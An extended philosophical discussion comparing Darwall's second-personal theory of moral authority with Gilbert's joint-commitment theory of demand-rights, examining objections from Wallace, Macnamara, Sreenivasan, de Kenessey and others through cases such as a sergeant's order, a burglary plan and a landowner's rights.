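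For step 4, Darwall compares making demands with giving advice. You can advise a man to take his medicine without supposing that he could ever see why he should. His reason for taking it is that it would do him good, whether or not he can appreciate that. But if you hold him responsible for ignoring a demand, you must suppose that he could have seen that it was legitimate, at least once someone pointed this out, and could have acted accordingly. Darwall calls this capacity second-personal competence. A man who lacked it might still be frightened into complying with a demand, but he couldn't be accountable for refusing.

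Darwall finds much of this in Samuel Pufendorf, a seventeenth-century German jurist who thought that moral obligations come from God's commands. Pufendorf saw that even a very strong reason is not enough for an obligation, which also requires someone with legitimate authority over the person obligated. James, in *Legal and Other Governance in Second Person Perspective*, uses "Pufendorf's Point" for the further idea that the person must be able to appreciate the reasons addressed to him and hold himself responsible for acting on them. Darwall uses these ideas to argue against Pufendorf that if God's authority is legitimate, people must be able to hold themselves to God's commands, so God cannot be the only one with authority over them. Stern describes another tension that Darwall finds in Pufendorf. God supposedly commands people to recognise one another's dignity and rights, but if all authority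 belonged to God, they would have no such standing to recognise.

### From competence to equal authority

Nothing so far shows that people have equal authority. A sergeant can order a private to do ten push-ups, but not vice versa. Darwall argues that even this order presupposes an authority they share.

The sergeant wants the push-ups done, but she also holds the private responsible for doing them, and would think him to blame if he refused without an excuse. She therefore supposes that he could see for himself that he was to blame, so he must have the authority to make the demand of himself. If she warns him that she will put him in detention if he disobeys, she must distinguish this warning from the same threat made by someone with no right to make it. Darwall thinks she must also accept that the unauthorised threat would violate the private's standing as a free and rational agent. So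 by giving him an order, she commits herself to recognising that he has a standing of his own, which limits how others may direct his will.

This last idea comes from J. G. Fichte, who in the 1790s made the "summons" that one free agent addresses to another central to his philosophy. James calls this idea "Fichte's Point". Others infringe the addressee's authority if the way they address him does not leave him free to comply for the right reasons. Schaab, in *Kant and the Second Person*, explains the contrast by distinguishing holding people accountable from what Darwall calls goading them. Someone who goads a man appeals to what he already wants or fears, while holding him accountable involves trying to get him to accept freely that the demand is legitimate, which means making it from a standpoint that both people can share.

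The weak point in Darwall's argument is the move from sharing a standpoint to having equal authority. An aristocrat might think that his servants can understand their duties and blame themselves for neglecting them, but can demand nothing of him. He would then grant them second-personal competence, and even some authority over themselves. Darwall would ask him about unauthorised threats, but the aristocrat could reply that a stranger who threatened his servants would wrong *him*, by usurping his place. To rule out this reply, Darwall needs the premise that the threat wrongs the servants themselves. That premise is true, but the aristocrat can give orders without accepting it.

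If the argument succeeds, it limits every kind of authority, including the sergeant's, because each must be justifiable to the people under it as equals. Darwall concludes that an act is wrong if it violates a principle that nobody could reasonably reject as a basis for holding one another accountable. This is a form of contractualism, which T. M. Scanlon has done most to develop. Darwall also thinks he has supplied an argument that Kant needed. According to Schaab, Darwall reasons that people must be able to work out what they can demand of one another simply as participants in making demands, whatever any particular person demands, and that this leads them to Kant's Categorical Imperative. But Darwall admits to Marshall that someone could start from equal authority and defend a version of rule utilitarianism instead, so even he doesn't think equal authority alone settles what people may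 demand.

### The authority of victims and the authority of everyone

Darwall uses Nowheresville, a society Joel Feinberg invented, to explain what the wronged party's individual authority adds. Suppose the people there think it wrong to step on someone's feet unless she doesn't mind. Whether she minds is then just a fact about the situation, like whether she is wearing boots. She can say that she doesn't mind, but she can't consent, because consenting releases someone from what they would otherwise owe you, and people in Nowheresville have no notion of owing one another anything.

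Apologies depend on the same authority. Darwall points out that if a victim reads in the offender's diary that he admits his guilt and sincerely regrets what he did, she has not found an apology. To apologise, the offender has to address her, and in doing so he recognises that she can hold him answerable and can accept or reject the apology. It is also up to her whether to forgive him. Other people can stop being angry with him, but they can't forgive him for what he did to her.

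Representative authority, which everyone has, isn't discretionary in this way. Darwall likens it to the authority behind a criminal prosecution. The murder case against O. J. Simpson was called *The People of the State of California v. O. J. Simpson*. Nicole Brown Simpson's estate and Ronald Goldman's parents brought the civil case, and they could have decided not to. No particular person gets to decide whether to hold someone responsible for doing wrong, as opposed to wronging a particular person.

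The comparison isn't perfect, since criminal courts act through officials, while Darwall gives representative authority to everyone. But he doesn't conclude that everyone may rebuke wrongdoers. In a footnote, he suggests that victims arguably have standing to express their resentment in complaints, while others don't necessarily have standing to express their blame. So someone who rightly blames a wrongdoer may still lack standing to tell him so. Darwall also allows that people who have broken a moral demand themselves may lose the authority to hold others to it.

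Darwall defines obligations to someone in parallel with obligations in general. An act violates an obligation to a person if and only if it would warrant her resentment if done without an excuse. The law of torts suggests an exception. A hiker who breaks into a cabin to survive a blizzard may owe the owner compensation, though the owner has no grounds for resentment. To cover such cases, Darwall proposes that an act infringes or violates a right if it would warrant resentment if done without any excuse or justification.

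Critics have found it hard to see who makes a demand when people exercise representative authority. Darwall answers that the moral community does. A review of his book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews casts doubt on this by distinguishing two uses of "we". Three strangers in different parts of a street can truly think "We are in a snowstorm", but this only combines three separate facts. "We are playing patty-cake" is true of two people only if both think it, and such a pair could make a promise or a demand together. Humanity as a whole looks more like the strangers. Darwall says that the moral community is an ideal, not an actual group, but Stern doubts that an ideal community's demands could create actual obligations, any more than a hypothetical contract can bind people who never signed it.

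### Whether obligations to someone come first

R. Jay Wallace thinks Darwall is wrong to explain obligations by people's authority to make demands. A sergeant creates a reason by giving an order, but people who blame a wrongdoer don't create the obligation he violated. Wallace therefore suggests that directed obligations are basic, and that people have the authority to make demands because others already owe them something. His example is his own indignation at how Robert Mugabe, then president of Zimbabwe, treated dissidents. Mugabe had good reason to treat them humanely, but not because Wallace had any authority over him; if anyone's authority was at issue, it was the dissidents'.

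Darwall agrees that only the dissidents had individual authority, but he thinks Wallace must also recognise representative authority. Otherwise, Wallace's indignation could only be a way of informing Mugabe of what he owed the dissidents or an attempt to push him around, and neither describes it well. In Darwall's view, people who blame a wrongdoer second a demand that the moral community already makes of everyone.

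Darwall also argues that to accept the dissidents' complaint, Mugabe would have to accept that he was culpable. Hearing them out and putting up with their anger would not be enough. Accepting culpability means feeling guilty, and Darwall holds that people who feel guilty blame themselves from a standpoint that anyone can share. So the dissidents could not have their special authority over Mugabe unless everyone also had representative authority.

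This argument works only for moral obligations. As Darwall notes, Nietzsche objected only to turning debts between individuals into matters of guilt and conscience, not to the debts themselves or to creditors getting angry when debtors don't pay. Darwall replies that debts of Nietzsche's kind are not obligations whose violation *wrongs* anyone, but this still allows people to owe each other things without involving the moral community.

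Cases of forgiveness are better evidence for representative authority. If all the dissidents had forgiven Mugabe, Wallace's indignation would still have made sense, which is hard to explain if an onlooker can only repeat the victims' complaint.

Schaab compares Darwall's theory with the one that Wallace and Ariel Zylberman have since developed, in which people's claims against one another are basic and don't derive from any authority to make demands. Both theories have to explain why obligations appear to settle what to do, why they concern what the agent in particular does, and why people can hold the agent accountable for violating them. Wallace and Zylberman seem to explain all three features by pointing to obligations such as promises. If you have promised to call a friend tomorrow, you plan the rest of the day around the call, and you can't excuse breaking the promise by saying that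 this led other people to keep theirs.

Schaab objects that promises have these features because they create obligations, so pointing to promises gives examples of the features without explaining them. Wallace and Zylberman would have to say why owing something *to someone* produces these features. A natural answer is Feinberg's, that to have a claim is to be in a position to make one, but this would bring back the authority they wanted to do without. If a claim is instead just a fact about how two people are related, such as one being the other's teacher, someone who ignores it has made a mistake, but it isn't clear why he should have to answer to anybody.

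Wallace and Zylberman raise another objection, which Schaab calls the Problem of Antecedence. People had an obligation not to enslave others before anyone demanded that they stop, and this obligation seems to have made the demand legitimate. Schaab replies that obligations depend on what people have the authority to demand, not on what they do demand, and compares making demands to playing chess. Nobody can castle except under the rules of chess, so the rules don't restrict an activity that exists without them. Similarly, the conditions for making a legitimate demand are part of what a demand is, and people make some demands, such as the demand not to be enslaved, just by being persons who take part in the practice of making demands.

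The chess comparison answers the objection that Darwall relies on moral rules from outside the practice of making demands. But Schaab also accepts that there would be no obligations if nobody ever made any demands, which concedes part of Wallace and Zylberman's worry. If people in some society were so cowed that they had stopped demanding anything of anyone, it would still be wrong to enslave them. Schaab could say that demands made elsewhere keep the practice going, but it is strange that the wrong done to these people should depend on what others demand.

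Stern raises a similar objection with two examples. In the first, a passer-by sees one person standing on another's foot and causing great pain, and could easily stop it. He seems to have an obligation to help because the victim is suffering, but Darwall does not count suffering in itself as a second-personal reason. Darwall could say that the victim would resent the passer-by for walking on, and can therefore demand his help. Stern replies that failing to help would wrong the victim, and that this could create the obligation whether or not she can demand anything.

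In the second example, Stern's dog is ill and needs a vet. The dog can't demand treatment, so Darwall has to say that the moral community demands it for her. Darwall leaves open that people may have obligations to animals and very young children. But then the one who has the claim isn't the one who can press it, which makes it harder to maintain that having a claim consists in having the authority to make demands.

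### Whether blame addresses a demand

In *Taking Demands Out of Blame*, Macnamara attacks step 3 of the argument from wrongness. Her simplest objection is that demanding is a speech act and an unexpressed emotion is not. Darwall calls such emotions "quasi speech acts", which Macnamara thinks only draws attention to the problem. This objection is not very damaging, because Macnamara herself suggests that unexpressed resentment may be a form of address, as an unsent invitation is, and Darwall could say much the same about an unsent demand.

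Macnamara's examples are a bigger problem for Darwall. In one, you have promised to have dinner with a friend on Friday, and then someone you have long admired asks you out for the same evening. You ask your friend to release you from the promise, and she refuses for no good reason. Macnamara thinks you can rightly resent this, although you know you have no authority to demand that she release you. In another, an elderly couple on a crowded train politely ask a man to move so that they can sit together, and he refuses. You are indignant, even though he is entitled to keep his seat.

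Macnamara explains these cases by saying that demanding something subordinates another person's will to your own, which requires authority, while emotions are ways of recognising that someone has done something wrong or bad. This account of demanding fits commands better than demands, which insist on what the other person already has to do. The examples still hold on this view of demands, since you can't insist that your friend release you when she doesn't owe it to you.

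Darwall could respond in two ways. He could say that you resent your friend for giving your request so little thought, and that you *can* demand that she take it seriously. This is plausible between friends but less so on the train, where he would do better to say that you feel contempt for the man, which doesn't involve addressing a demand to him. Macnamara's own description of the onlooker's reaction, "What a jerk", suits contempt quite well. But Darwall will be sorting the emotions to fit his theory unless he can tell contempt from indignation without first asking whether anyone had the authority to make a demand.

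Macnamara also asks what resentment could be a demand *for*. Suppose someone trips you on purpose. If you are demanding that he not trip people, he can fully satisfy you by saying "Okay, I won't trip you in the future", which ignores what he has just done. If you are demanding that he feel guilty, he can't comply, because nobody can feel guilty on command. If you are demanding only an apology, an insincere one should fully satisfy you, but it doesn't.

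The claim about guilt is the doubtful one. As Darwall observes, people who are working something out together can demand consistency of each other. Nobody can change their beliefs on command, just as nobody can feel guilt on command, but people can comply by attending to the reasons. An offender can likewise attend to what he did.

If Macnamara is right, people can blame a wrongdoer without claiming any authority over him, and step 3 fails. But she does connect wrongdoing with authority through another kind of blame, "enforcement blame", which requires authority and is appropriate only when someone has done wrong. Darwall could try to rebuild his argument on enforcement blame. He would then have to show that thinking an act wrong commits people to that kind of blame in particular, and he could no longer appeal to the familiar experience of resentment to show it.

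### Whether presupposing authority makes it real

Even if every step succeeds, the argument shows only what people presuppose when they make demands. Darwall acknowledges that a sceptic can accept his account of what moral obligation is and still deny that it gives anyone a genuine reason to act. Similarly, an atheist can explain what a sin is without believing that anyone sins. The review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews gives the example of duelling. In a culture of honour, a man who has insulted your family must accept a duel if you insist on it, but someone who agrees that refusing is ungentlemanly and sees no reason to care makes no mistake.

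Darwall can reply to sceptics who make demands themselves that they are inconsistent, like a man who denies that anyone has authority over anyone else but resents the neighbour who takes his parking space. But the man could become consistent by giving up his resentment instead of his scepticism. Darwall therefore also wants to show, as he tells the journal ethic@, that second-personal reasons have a place in a general theory of practical reason. According to the review, he mainly argues that they are compatible with the leading theories of what a reason is, and that we have no more cause to be sceptical about them than about other reasons. This removes an obstacle to believing in second-personal reasons, but it doesn't show that there are any. David Enoch goes further than sceptics who doubt the force of these reasons. He argues, as Peter (2014) reports in *Second-personal Reason-giving*,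 that we can fully explain the phenomena Darwall discusses without them.

Kant had a more ambitious argument, which Schaab examines. A prince threatens to execute a man unless he gives false testimony against someone honourable. Whatever the man does, he recognises that he ought to refuse and therefore that he can. Kant infers that the moral law binds him. Darwall accepts this argument only if "ought" already means that others can hold the man accountable for whether he refuses. The argument then can't persuade anyone who doubts that people have the authority to hold one another accountable.

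The reviewer also asks why someone couldn't opt out, like the solitary walker in Rousseau. Darwall says that such a person would fail to appreciate reasons visible from a more comprehensive point of view. But this doesn't fit easily with his criticism of Kant. Darwall describes a "naïve practical reasoner" to show that morality does not follow from rational agency alone. This agent acts to bring about good states of affairs and has no notion of being accountable to anyone, yet Darwall insists that such an agent is possible and rational. The reviewer asks why the naïve reasoner isn't then just a different kind of agent, no more defective than an oak tree is for being unable to walk.

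Darwall could reply that the naïve reasoner, unlike the oak, deliberates about what to do and can therefore overlook something that bears on the answer. The reply is fair only if second-personal reasons do bear on the answer, which the sceptic doubts. Darwall's argument is more useful against someone like the aristocrat, who makes demands freely and has to explain why people who can answer to him can't also call him to account.

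## Whether either account depends on the other

Darwall thinks that people can't bind themselves together unless they already have authority over one another. If he is right, Gilbert's account is incomplete without his. Gilbert thinks nobody has yet shown that people have any such authority apart from joint commitments, and she suspects that they don't. In that case, people will have the authority Darwall describes only once they have jointly committed themselves in a way that provides it. If neither of them is right about this, joint commitment and mutual accountability could be two separate sources of standing. Marta could demand that José walk on because they set out together, and the train passenger could demand that the stranger get off her foot because they are both persons.

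The journal *Philosophy and Phenomenological Research* published a symposium on Gilbert's *Rights and Demands*. Watson commented on the book, as did Darwall in *On Margaret Gilbert's Rights and Demands* (2023), and Gilbert replied in *Responses to Darwall, Watson, Arneson, and Helmreich* (2023). Her replies to them concern the capacity for demand-rights, morality and the will as different sources of what people ought to do, and what people presuppose when they form a joint commitment.

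### Darwall's argument from normative powers

A normative power is the authority to change what people owe one another by addressing them. In *Bipolar Obligation*, Darwall counts promising, consenting and making agreements as uses of such powers, and even asking someone to do something. He thinks these acts create new obligations but also presuppose old ones. Applied to Gilbert, the argument goes like this:

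1. People who make a promise or an agreement use a normative power.
2. People can use a normative power only by addressing each other, and each must recognise the other's authority to take part.
3. The authority they recognise, and the rights and obligations that go with it, exist independently of what they are now doing.
4. People who jointly commit themselves use a normative power.
5. So people can jointly commit themselves only if they already have authority over, and obligations to, one another.

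The example of consent best supports premise 3. A patient who consents to an operation releases the surgeon from a duty not to cut her open, which she could not do if he had no such duty. Similarly, Darwall says that a victim can forgive an offender only if she had the authority to hold him responsible.

It is less obvious that promises work this way, because a promise can create an obligation where there was none. When Laura promises to call Sam this evening, she may already owe it to him not to deceive him about whether she means it or bully him into accepting. But these duties look like conditions for promising fairly, not for promising at all, since someone who makes a promise in bad faith has still made one and is usually held to it. It is more plausible that Laura must have authority over her own evening before she can give Sam a say in it, but that assumes much less than the equal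 authority of all persons.

Gilbert has to reject premise 3 as applied to joint commitments. She holds that people become jointly committed whenever they openly express their readiness under common knowledge, and if that is sufficient, they don't need any prior authority. They do need certain abilities, such as the ability to understand what they are committing themselves to, but that is different from needing an authority. Similarly, someone has to be able to speak in order to shout but doesn't need anybody's permission.

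Establishing premise 3 would give Darwall a stronger conclusion than his argument from blame does. That argument shows only that people who make demands take their authority for granted, and they could be mistaken. But if an agreement binds people, whatever it needs in order to bind them must actually be in place. Anyone who believes in binding agreements, as Gilbert does, and also accepts premise 3 would have to accept that people have authority over one another before they agree to anything.

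The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave a similar argument in 1955, concluding that if there are any moral rights, everyone has an equal right to be free. According to Sreenivasan, Gilbert examines Hart's argument and some considerations from Darwall, and does not accept that either shows that standing has a source besides joint commitment.

Others doubt that people have these powers. Murphy (2025), in *If You Do Have the Power to Promise, We'll Grant you All*, argues against natural normative powers and describes how much political theorists have built on promises since the early modern period. Grotius, for instance, relied on the fiction of an implicit promise to explain why property conventions bind anyone. If people can bind themselves by promising only because their society has a practice of promising, we can't infer from premise 1 what authority they have simply as persons. This wouldn't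 help Gilbert, though, because she also thinks that people can bind themselves without relying on a social practice.

### Actual groups and the moral community

Darwall makes a related claim in a commentary on the psychologist Michael Tomasello, who explains people's sense of obligation by the way they form a "we" when they work together. Darwall objects that no actual group can create obligations without a moral community in the background. His view that the wronged party's individual authority depends on everyone's representative authority suggests why:

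1. If José owes it to Marta to walk on, he wrongs her by stopping without an excuse.
2. An act that wrongs someone is also wrong, other things being equal.
3. An act is wrong only if everyone, as a member of the moral community, has the authority to demand that people not do it.
4. So José can owe it to Marta to walk on only if everyone has this authority.

Gilbert can accept premise 1 if "wrongs her" means only that José fails to give Marta what he owes her. But then Gilbert will reject premise 2, because she denies that an obligation to someone must contain a plain duty. The burglar who abandons his post fails his accomplice, but he does nothing wrong by leaving.

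Darwall sets aside obligations of custom, etiquette and law, because they can exist even if nobody has any reason to fulfil them. He also discusses rule consequentialists, who think people should follow whichever rules would do the most good. They would probably favour rules that let the recipient of a promise insist on it or release the promiser from it. But in Darwall's view, these rules would have no force of their own, and the promiser's only genuine obligation would be the undirected one to follow useful rules.

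He could say the same about the walk to the bank. On this view, Marta and José have made a small rule for themselves, and if José ought to follow it, that must be because morality requires him to. Gilbert also doubts that rules have force of their own. In *Human Rights in Light of the Foregoing*, the last chapter of *Rights and Demands*, she argues that institutional rights are, as such, "normatively inert", meaning that an institution's granting someone a right doesn't by itself give anybody a reason to respect it.

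Darwall and Gilbert agree that a rule doesn't bind people merely by existing. But Gilbert thinks people can also bind themselves by an act of will, which creates an obligation that is neither moral nor merely conventional. Darwall's argument doesn't rule this out, because he considers only moral obligations and obligations that may give people no reasons at all.

If Sophia made a real error by walking away from Cafe Rosso after deciding to have lunch there, her will alone was enough to determine what she ought to do, and it would be strange if two people couldn't do the same jointly. But if her decision gave her no reason to go there, Marta and José's commitment probably can't bind them without support from morality, and Darwall's claim about groups is much more plausible.

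### Whether there are moral demand-rights without joint commitment

Gilbert turns to morality in two chapters that share the title "Are There any Moral Demand-Rights?" As Watson reconstructs it, her argument extends the reasoning behind the joint-commitment conjecture:

1. A demand-right must have a ground.
2. The only convincing ground that anyone has found is joint commitment.
3. People create joint commitments by willing them, but they cannot will moral rights and obligations into existence.
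4. So it is reasonable to suppose that there are no moral demand-rights.

Oberdiek (2019), in *Review of "Rights and Demands"*, points out that Gilbert does not deny that people have moral rights, although she finds these rights more problematic than many philosophers do. She denies only that human rights are demand-rights. Her own wording is even more cautious. In her chapter on human rights, she calls the possibility of moral demand-rights that don't depend on human commitments "moot". If people want everyone to have such standing, Gilbert writes, the only way to achieve this "may well be the creation of joint commitments that do not yet ...".

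Watson finds the conclusion startling because it seems to conflict with basic parts of morality, though he adds that "demand-right" is a technical term and that the conflict may shrink once Gilbert has explained it. It does shrink somewhat, since Gilbert can say that torturing a prisoner is wrong, that it violates his moral rights, and that other people ought to stop it. But she can't say that the prisoner has the standing to demand that it stop unless he and his torturer are parties to a suitable joint commitment. That restriction is hard to believe, and there is nothing very technical about it.

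Darwall would reject premise 1 if the ground has to be something other than authority. If nothing outside his circle of four ideas can ground the ideas in it, looking for a ground there is a mistake, and failing to find one is no evidence against moral demand-rights. If the ground may lie inside the circle, he would instead reject premise 2 and say that each person's standing rests on the equal authority everyone has.

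Gilbert could fairly object that this makes Darwall's view very hard to test. Her best answer would be to derive Marta's standing from an "ought" that involves nobody's authority, which would show that she has entered the circle from outside. But if an act's belonging to its co-authors already means that they may demand it, she started inside the circle. So premise 2 counts against Darwall only if the co-authorship argument meets a standard that Gilbert thinks his account fails.

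Sreenivasan challenges the argument with the example of property. If an owner's standing to demand that strangers keep off her land came from joint commitments, she would need one with everyone in the world. Grotius imagined such a worldwide agreement to explain property, and Filmer and Locke ridiculed him for it. Gilbert's proposal about human rights is less fanciful, because she suggests that people might *create* the commitments they need, not that they already have. But this doesn't explain the standing an owner already seems to have to order trespassers off her land.

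Another of Sreenivasan's objections shows that not all of the authority Darwall describes fits Gilbert's idea of a demand-right. When Sreenivasan was a toddler in Germany, strangers in a public park would correct his mother on how to bring up her children. They evidently thought they had standing to demand that she do her duty. Suppose they were right. Gilbert equates having standing to demand an act with being owed it, so it would follow that Sreenivasan's mother owed it to these strangers to raise her children well. That is absurd, because she presumably owed it to her children.

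Representative authority is meant to be a standing that people have even though nobody owes them anything in particular. So Gilbert has to deny that anyone has it or give up her equivalence. Darwall could lose the argument about moral demand-rights and still keep representative authority, because he holds that individual authority depends on representative authority but not the reverse. The resulting morality would be strange, since any stranger could demand that the torturer stop but the prisoner would have no special standing as his victim.

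### Whether the dependence leads to a regress

Gilbert denies that people need prior authority to commit themselves jointly, and this spares her a regress. If they did need it, and all authority came from joint commitments, Marta and José would need an earlier joint commitment before they could agree to walk to the bank, and a still earlier one before that, so nobody could ever have made a first agreement. If Gilbert accepted that people need prior authority, she would therefore have to give up her conjecture that joint commitment is the only source of standing.

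The regress doesn't arise again for Darwall. In his view nobody confers basic authority on anyone, so nobody needs prior authority to confer it. People have it because they are persons who can hold themselves and each other to demands. It is reasonable to stop there, because conferred authority must ultimately come from someone whose authority was not conferred.

But the regress shows only that some authority must come from something other than earlier authority, not that Darwall has identified the right source. Darwall says this authority comes with being a person, while Gilbert says it comes with creating a constraint together. If authority can exist without anyone having conferred it, Gilbert can ask why it couldn't also arise between two people who had none before.

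How much Gilbert's non-moral "ought" helps depends on what needs explaining. Sophia could decide where to have lunch without having authority over anyone else or being authorised by anyone. If her decision created an "ought", and Marta and José's joint commitment did too, there is no regress about how people come to be bound.

Marta's standing is harder to explain. Before they set out, she had no say over where José walked, and now she does. The natural explanation is that José gave her a say, but he could do this only if he already had authority over his own walking, which brings back Darwall's point. Gilbert can reply that the two of them made a new joint commitment and gained their authority by making it, so José didn't hand anything over. This avoids the regress if the co-authorship argument works, but calling the "ought" non-moral doesn't support that argument, because someone can still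 ask why any "ought", moral or not, should give Marta authority over José.

### Demands as proposals in joint deliberation

De Kenessey offers a way to explain standing that starts from people deciding together what to do, rather than from joint commitment or basic authority. They can also decide together what just one of them will do. He sees a demand as a proposal within this process that stands unless someone challenges it. The speaker proposes something the other person already has decisive reason to do.

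A demand is more forceful than advice because the person making it is trying to settle what you will do, while advice and threats give you something to think about before you decide. If a friend advises you to read her favourite book, or threatens not to watch your favourite film unless you do, you can sensibly answer that you'll consider it. If she demands that you read it, the same answer could only be a joke.

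De Kenessey relies on Gilbert's work to show that an agreement is a single joint decision, not an exchange of promises. In one of Gilbert's examples, Rita and Peter agree that she will walk Fido and he will groom Tibbles. If they had exchanged promises, Peter would still have to groom Tibbles after Rita broke hers. If each had instead promised to act *if* the other did, they could keep both promises by doing neither task. An agreement avoids both problems because it commits them to a single plan that includes both tasks. De Kenessey extends the idea to promises, which he treats as proposals for joint decisions about what the speaker will do. He defends that part of the theory again in *Promises as Proposals in Joint Practical Deliberation*.

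Darwall disagrees with Gilbert about why joint decisions bind people. He thinks morality already requires people to follow through on the plans they make with others, so two people who decide something together change only what their plan is. This makes it much less mysterious how people can create an obligation by talking, but it also means that agreements depend on morality to be binding.

The disagreement shows in a case where a gunman, Bert, proposes an agreement to Anna: she will fetch him a thousand dollars, and he won't shoot her. Anna answers, "Yessir." De Kenessey says this doesn't obligate her, because Bert was not deliberating with her in good faith. Gilbert, who thinks coerced agreements can bind, can say that Anna is obligated but would be right not to pay. Most people would probably side with de Kenessey. Darwall can explain why by saying that Bert violated the authority that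 an agreement presupposes.

De Kenessey explains standing to demand by the reasons people share. If he leaves the sink full of dirty dishes, his partner Dee Dee can demand that he wash them, because she has a strong reason of her own to want the kitchen clean. Their neighbour George can't, even if he knows about the dishes, because his reason is only a weak one. By contrast, anyone can demand that a man stop stamping on a child's sand castle, because everyone has as much reason as he does to care about the child's distress, not because he is harming everyone's interests.

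The shared reasons must also be strong enough by themselves to settle what the person ought to do. De Kenessey imagines that he ought to attend a conference, partly because he would see his friend Jane there but mainly because it would help his research. Jane can't demand that he come, because the reason they share, spending time together, wouldn't on its own outweigh his reasons for staying at home.

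De Kenessey thinks this theory vindicates Pufendorf's Point, as Darwall wants, since the other person can make the same demand of himself on the basis of the reasons they share. But de Kenessey derives this from facts about reasons, without first assuming that anyone has authority. Darwall would object that reasons alone don't create authority, however strong or widely shared they are.

De Kenessey's example of flossing makes this objection hard to answer. He thinks nobody can demand that he floss, because other people have much less reason than he does to care about his teeth. But a stranger presumably has as much reason to care about his future toothache as about an equally unpleasant disappointment for a child she has never met. If her concern for the child lets her demand that he stop stamping on the child's sand castle, her concern for his teeth should also let her demand that he spend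 two minutes flossing. De Kenessey could answer that strangers have a special reason to let people run their own lives, even badly. That is surely true, but the most natural explanation is that each person already has authority over their own life that others must respect.

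## Cases on which the two accounts give different verdicts

Gilbert and Darwall agree that Marta can demand that José keep walking, so her case doesn't help us choose between their accounts. More useful cases involve people who have a joint commitment but no moral obligation to keep it, people who owe each other something without having made any commitment, and people who seem to have lost or given up their standing.

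### Partners in a wrongful plan

On Gilbert's view, partners in any wrongful plan, like the two burglars, have the standing to hold each other to the plan, though they shouldn't use that standing. Gilbert adds that people may do their part in such plans even when they know they shouldn't, because they want to avoid their partners' rebukes or don't want to let them down.

On Darwall's view, a lookout who leaves his post doesn't wrong his partner, because an act that wrongs someone is also wrong, other things being equal. The lookout doesn't seem to have even a moral obligation to his partner that the duty not to burgle outweighs. Darwall's test for such an obligation is whether leaving without an excuse would warrant the partner's resentment, and it is hard to believe that it would. As a member of the moral community, however, the lookout does have the authority to demand that his partner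 stop and put back what he has taken. On Gilbert's account, the lookout has the authority to demand that his partner hurry up with the burglary.

Lefkowitz, reviewing *A Theory of Political Obligation*, discusses Gilbert's example in which Jack catches Carol robbing his house and she makes him promise at gunpoint not to call the police. Gilbert accepts that Jack has no moral duty to keep the promise and that Carol wouldn't be justified in rebuking him for breaking it, but thinks Carol has the standing to rebuke him. To show the appeal of this view, Lefkowitz imagines Fran, who also robbed Jack but never made him promise anything. If Jack called the police, a rebuke from Fran would be bizarre in a way that Carol's would not.

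Lefkowitz thinks the contrast shows only that joint commitments make people's behaviour intelligible. He doesn't think it would be contrary to reason for Jack to call the police just because he felt like it, as it would be if his commitment with Carol bound him. Lefkowitz seems right that we can explain the contrast without giving Carol any authority. Unlike Fran, she can cite a promise, and everyone knows what people use promises for. Darwall could say that Jack owes Carol his silence only in the sense that a man who has insulted your family owes you a duel.

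In the other example, Belle pays Alice to promise to kill Cass. Gilbert holds that Alice owes Belle the killing, even though Alice ought not to carry it out, and that this debt explains why Belle can demand compensation if Alice doesn't kill Cass. Lefkowitz replies that people can claim compensation only for what rightfully belongs to them, and Cass's death does not rightfully belong to Belle. If Belle has any claim, it is more plausibly to get her money back, and she could have that claim without having one to the killing.

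Lefkowitz also finds it odd that moral reasons could always override a genuine reason. This objection is weaker, because a reason can exist even if it is always overridden. But it suggests that Belle would have little authority even if Gilbert were right.

### A landowner and a stranger who have agreed to nothing

Sreenivasan's property objection relies on two distinctions from Jeremy Waldron. The first is between rights that hold against particular people, such as the right to have a promise kept, and rights that hold against everyone, such as the right not to be tortured. The second is between rights whose ground only some people satisfy and rights whose ground everyone satisfies. A joint commitment is a ground that only its parties satisfy, which makes it well suited to promises. But a landowner's right holds against everyone, including people she has never dealt with.

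Gilbert could deny that the landowner has a demand-right. Sreenivasan thinks this won't help, because a stranger plainly has a duty to the owner to keep off, and Gilbert holds that having a duty to someone is the same as that person having the standing to demand the act. In her reply to Kamm, Gilbert notes that Sreenivasan shares Kamm's concern about directed duties, and answers that the phrase "duty to" needs an interpretation. She can therefore grant that the stranger has a duty to the owner in another theorist's sense, such as a plain duty that protects the owner's interests, and still deny that the owner has the standing to demand that he perform it. This is consistent, but it means that a woman who finds a stranger in her kitchen has no more authority than a passer-by to order him out.

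A better reply would be that the owner and the stranger are parties to a joint commitment. According to Lefkowitz, Gilbert thinks people who have never met can be jointly committed if they share a conception of their population, such as "people living on the island". Each must be ready to be committed with all the others and must have expressed this readiness under that description, and this must be common knowledge. If the islanders have jointly accepted a rule against trespassing, one of them can order another off her land even if the two have never spoken. The law alone wouldn't be enough, because Gilbert holds, according to Oberdiek, that a legal system creates moral demand-rights only if joint commitments are involved.

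This reply doesn't cover a sailor who was shipwrecked on the island that morning. It also gives standing to too many people, because all the islanders are co-authors of the rule and any of them can therefore demand that the trespasser leave. Gilbert would have to explain why only the owner can invite him to stay, perhaps by saying that the rule gives her this power.

Darwall can easily explain the owner's special position if people morally owe it to her to keep off her land. She can then insist that they keep off or consent to a visit. But Darwall doesn't think law or custom gives people reasons just by existing, so he needs a moral argument for property. Cruft (2022) argues that human rights are morally grounded for the right-holder's sake, but that most of the property rights that make up individual wealth in modern markets are not. Cruft thinks this casts doubt on whether such property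 is really a right.

If Cruft is correct, Darwall's account can easily explain the woman's authority over her kitchen, but less easily explain authority over ten thousand empty acres. The train passenger with the sore foot is therefore a better counterexample to Gilbert's conjecture than the landowner, because we can believe she has a say over her own foot without relying on a theory of property.

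### A third party who demands that a debtor repay someone else

Suppose Dan owes Clara a hundred dollars, and Tom, who knows neither of them well, tells Dan to pay her back. On Gilbert's account, Tom has no standing to demand this unless he is a party to a relevant joint commitment. He might be, if he and Dan belong to a society that has jointly accepted a rule requiring its members to pay their debts.

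On Darwall's account, Tom's representative authority entitles him to blame Dan for not paying, though not necessarily to tell him so. Tom can't release Dan from the debt or forgive him for defaulting. Darwall allows that people specially related to a victim may have some standing of their own, though not the same as the victim's, so Clara's daughter could perhaps say things to Dan that Tom couldn't.

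Sreenivasan uses cases like Tom's to argue against Gilbert's claim that someone has the standing to demand an act if and only if the act is owed to them. He observes that in "Anglo-Saxon culture" people mostly don't regard a debt as the business of strangers, but that Locke thought everyone in the state of nature had the authority to enforce the law of nature. We can imagine a milder arrangement in which everyone has the authority only to say "tut, tut". Tom could then demand that Dan repay Clara, but Dan still wouldn't owe Tom the money.

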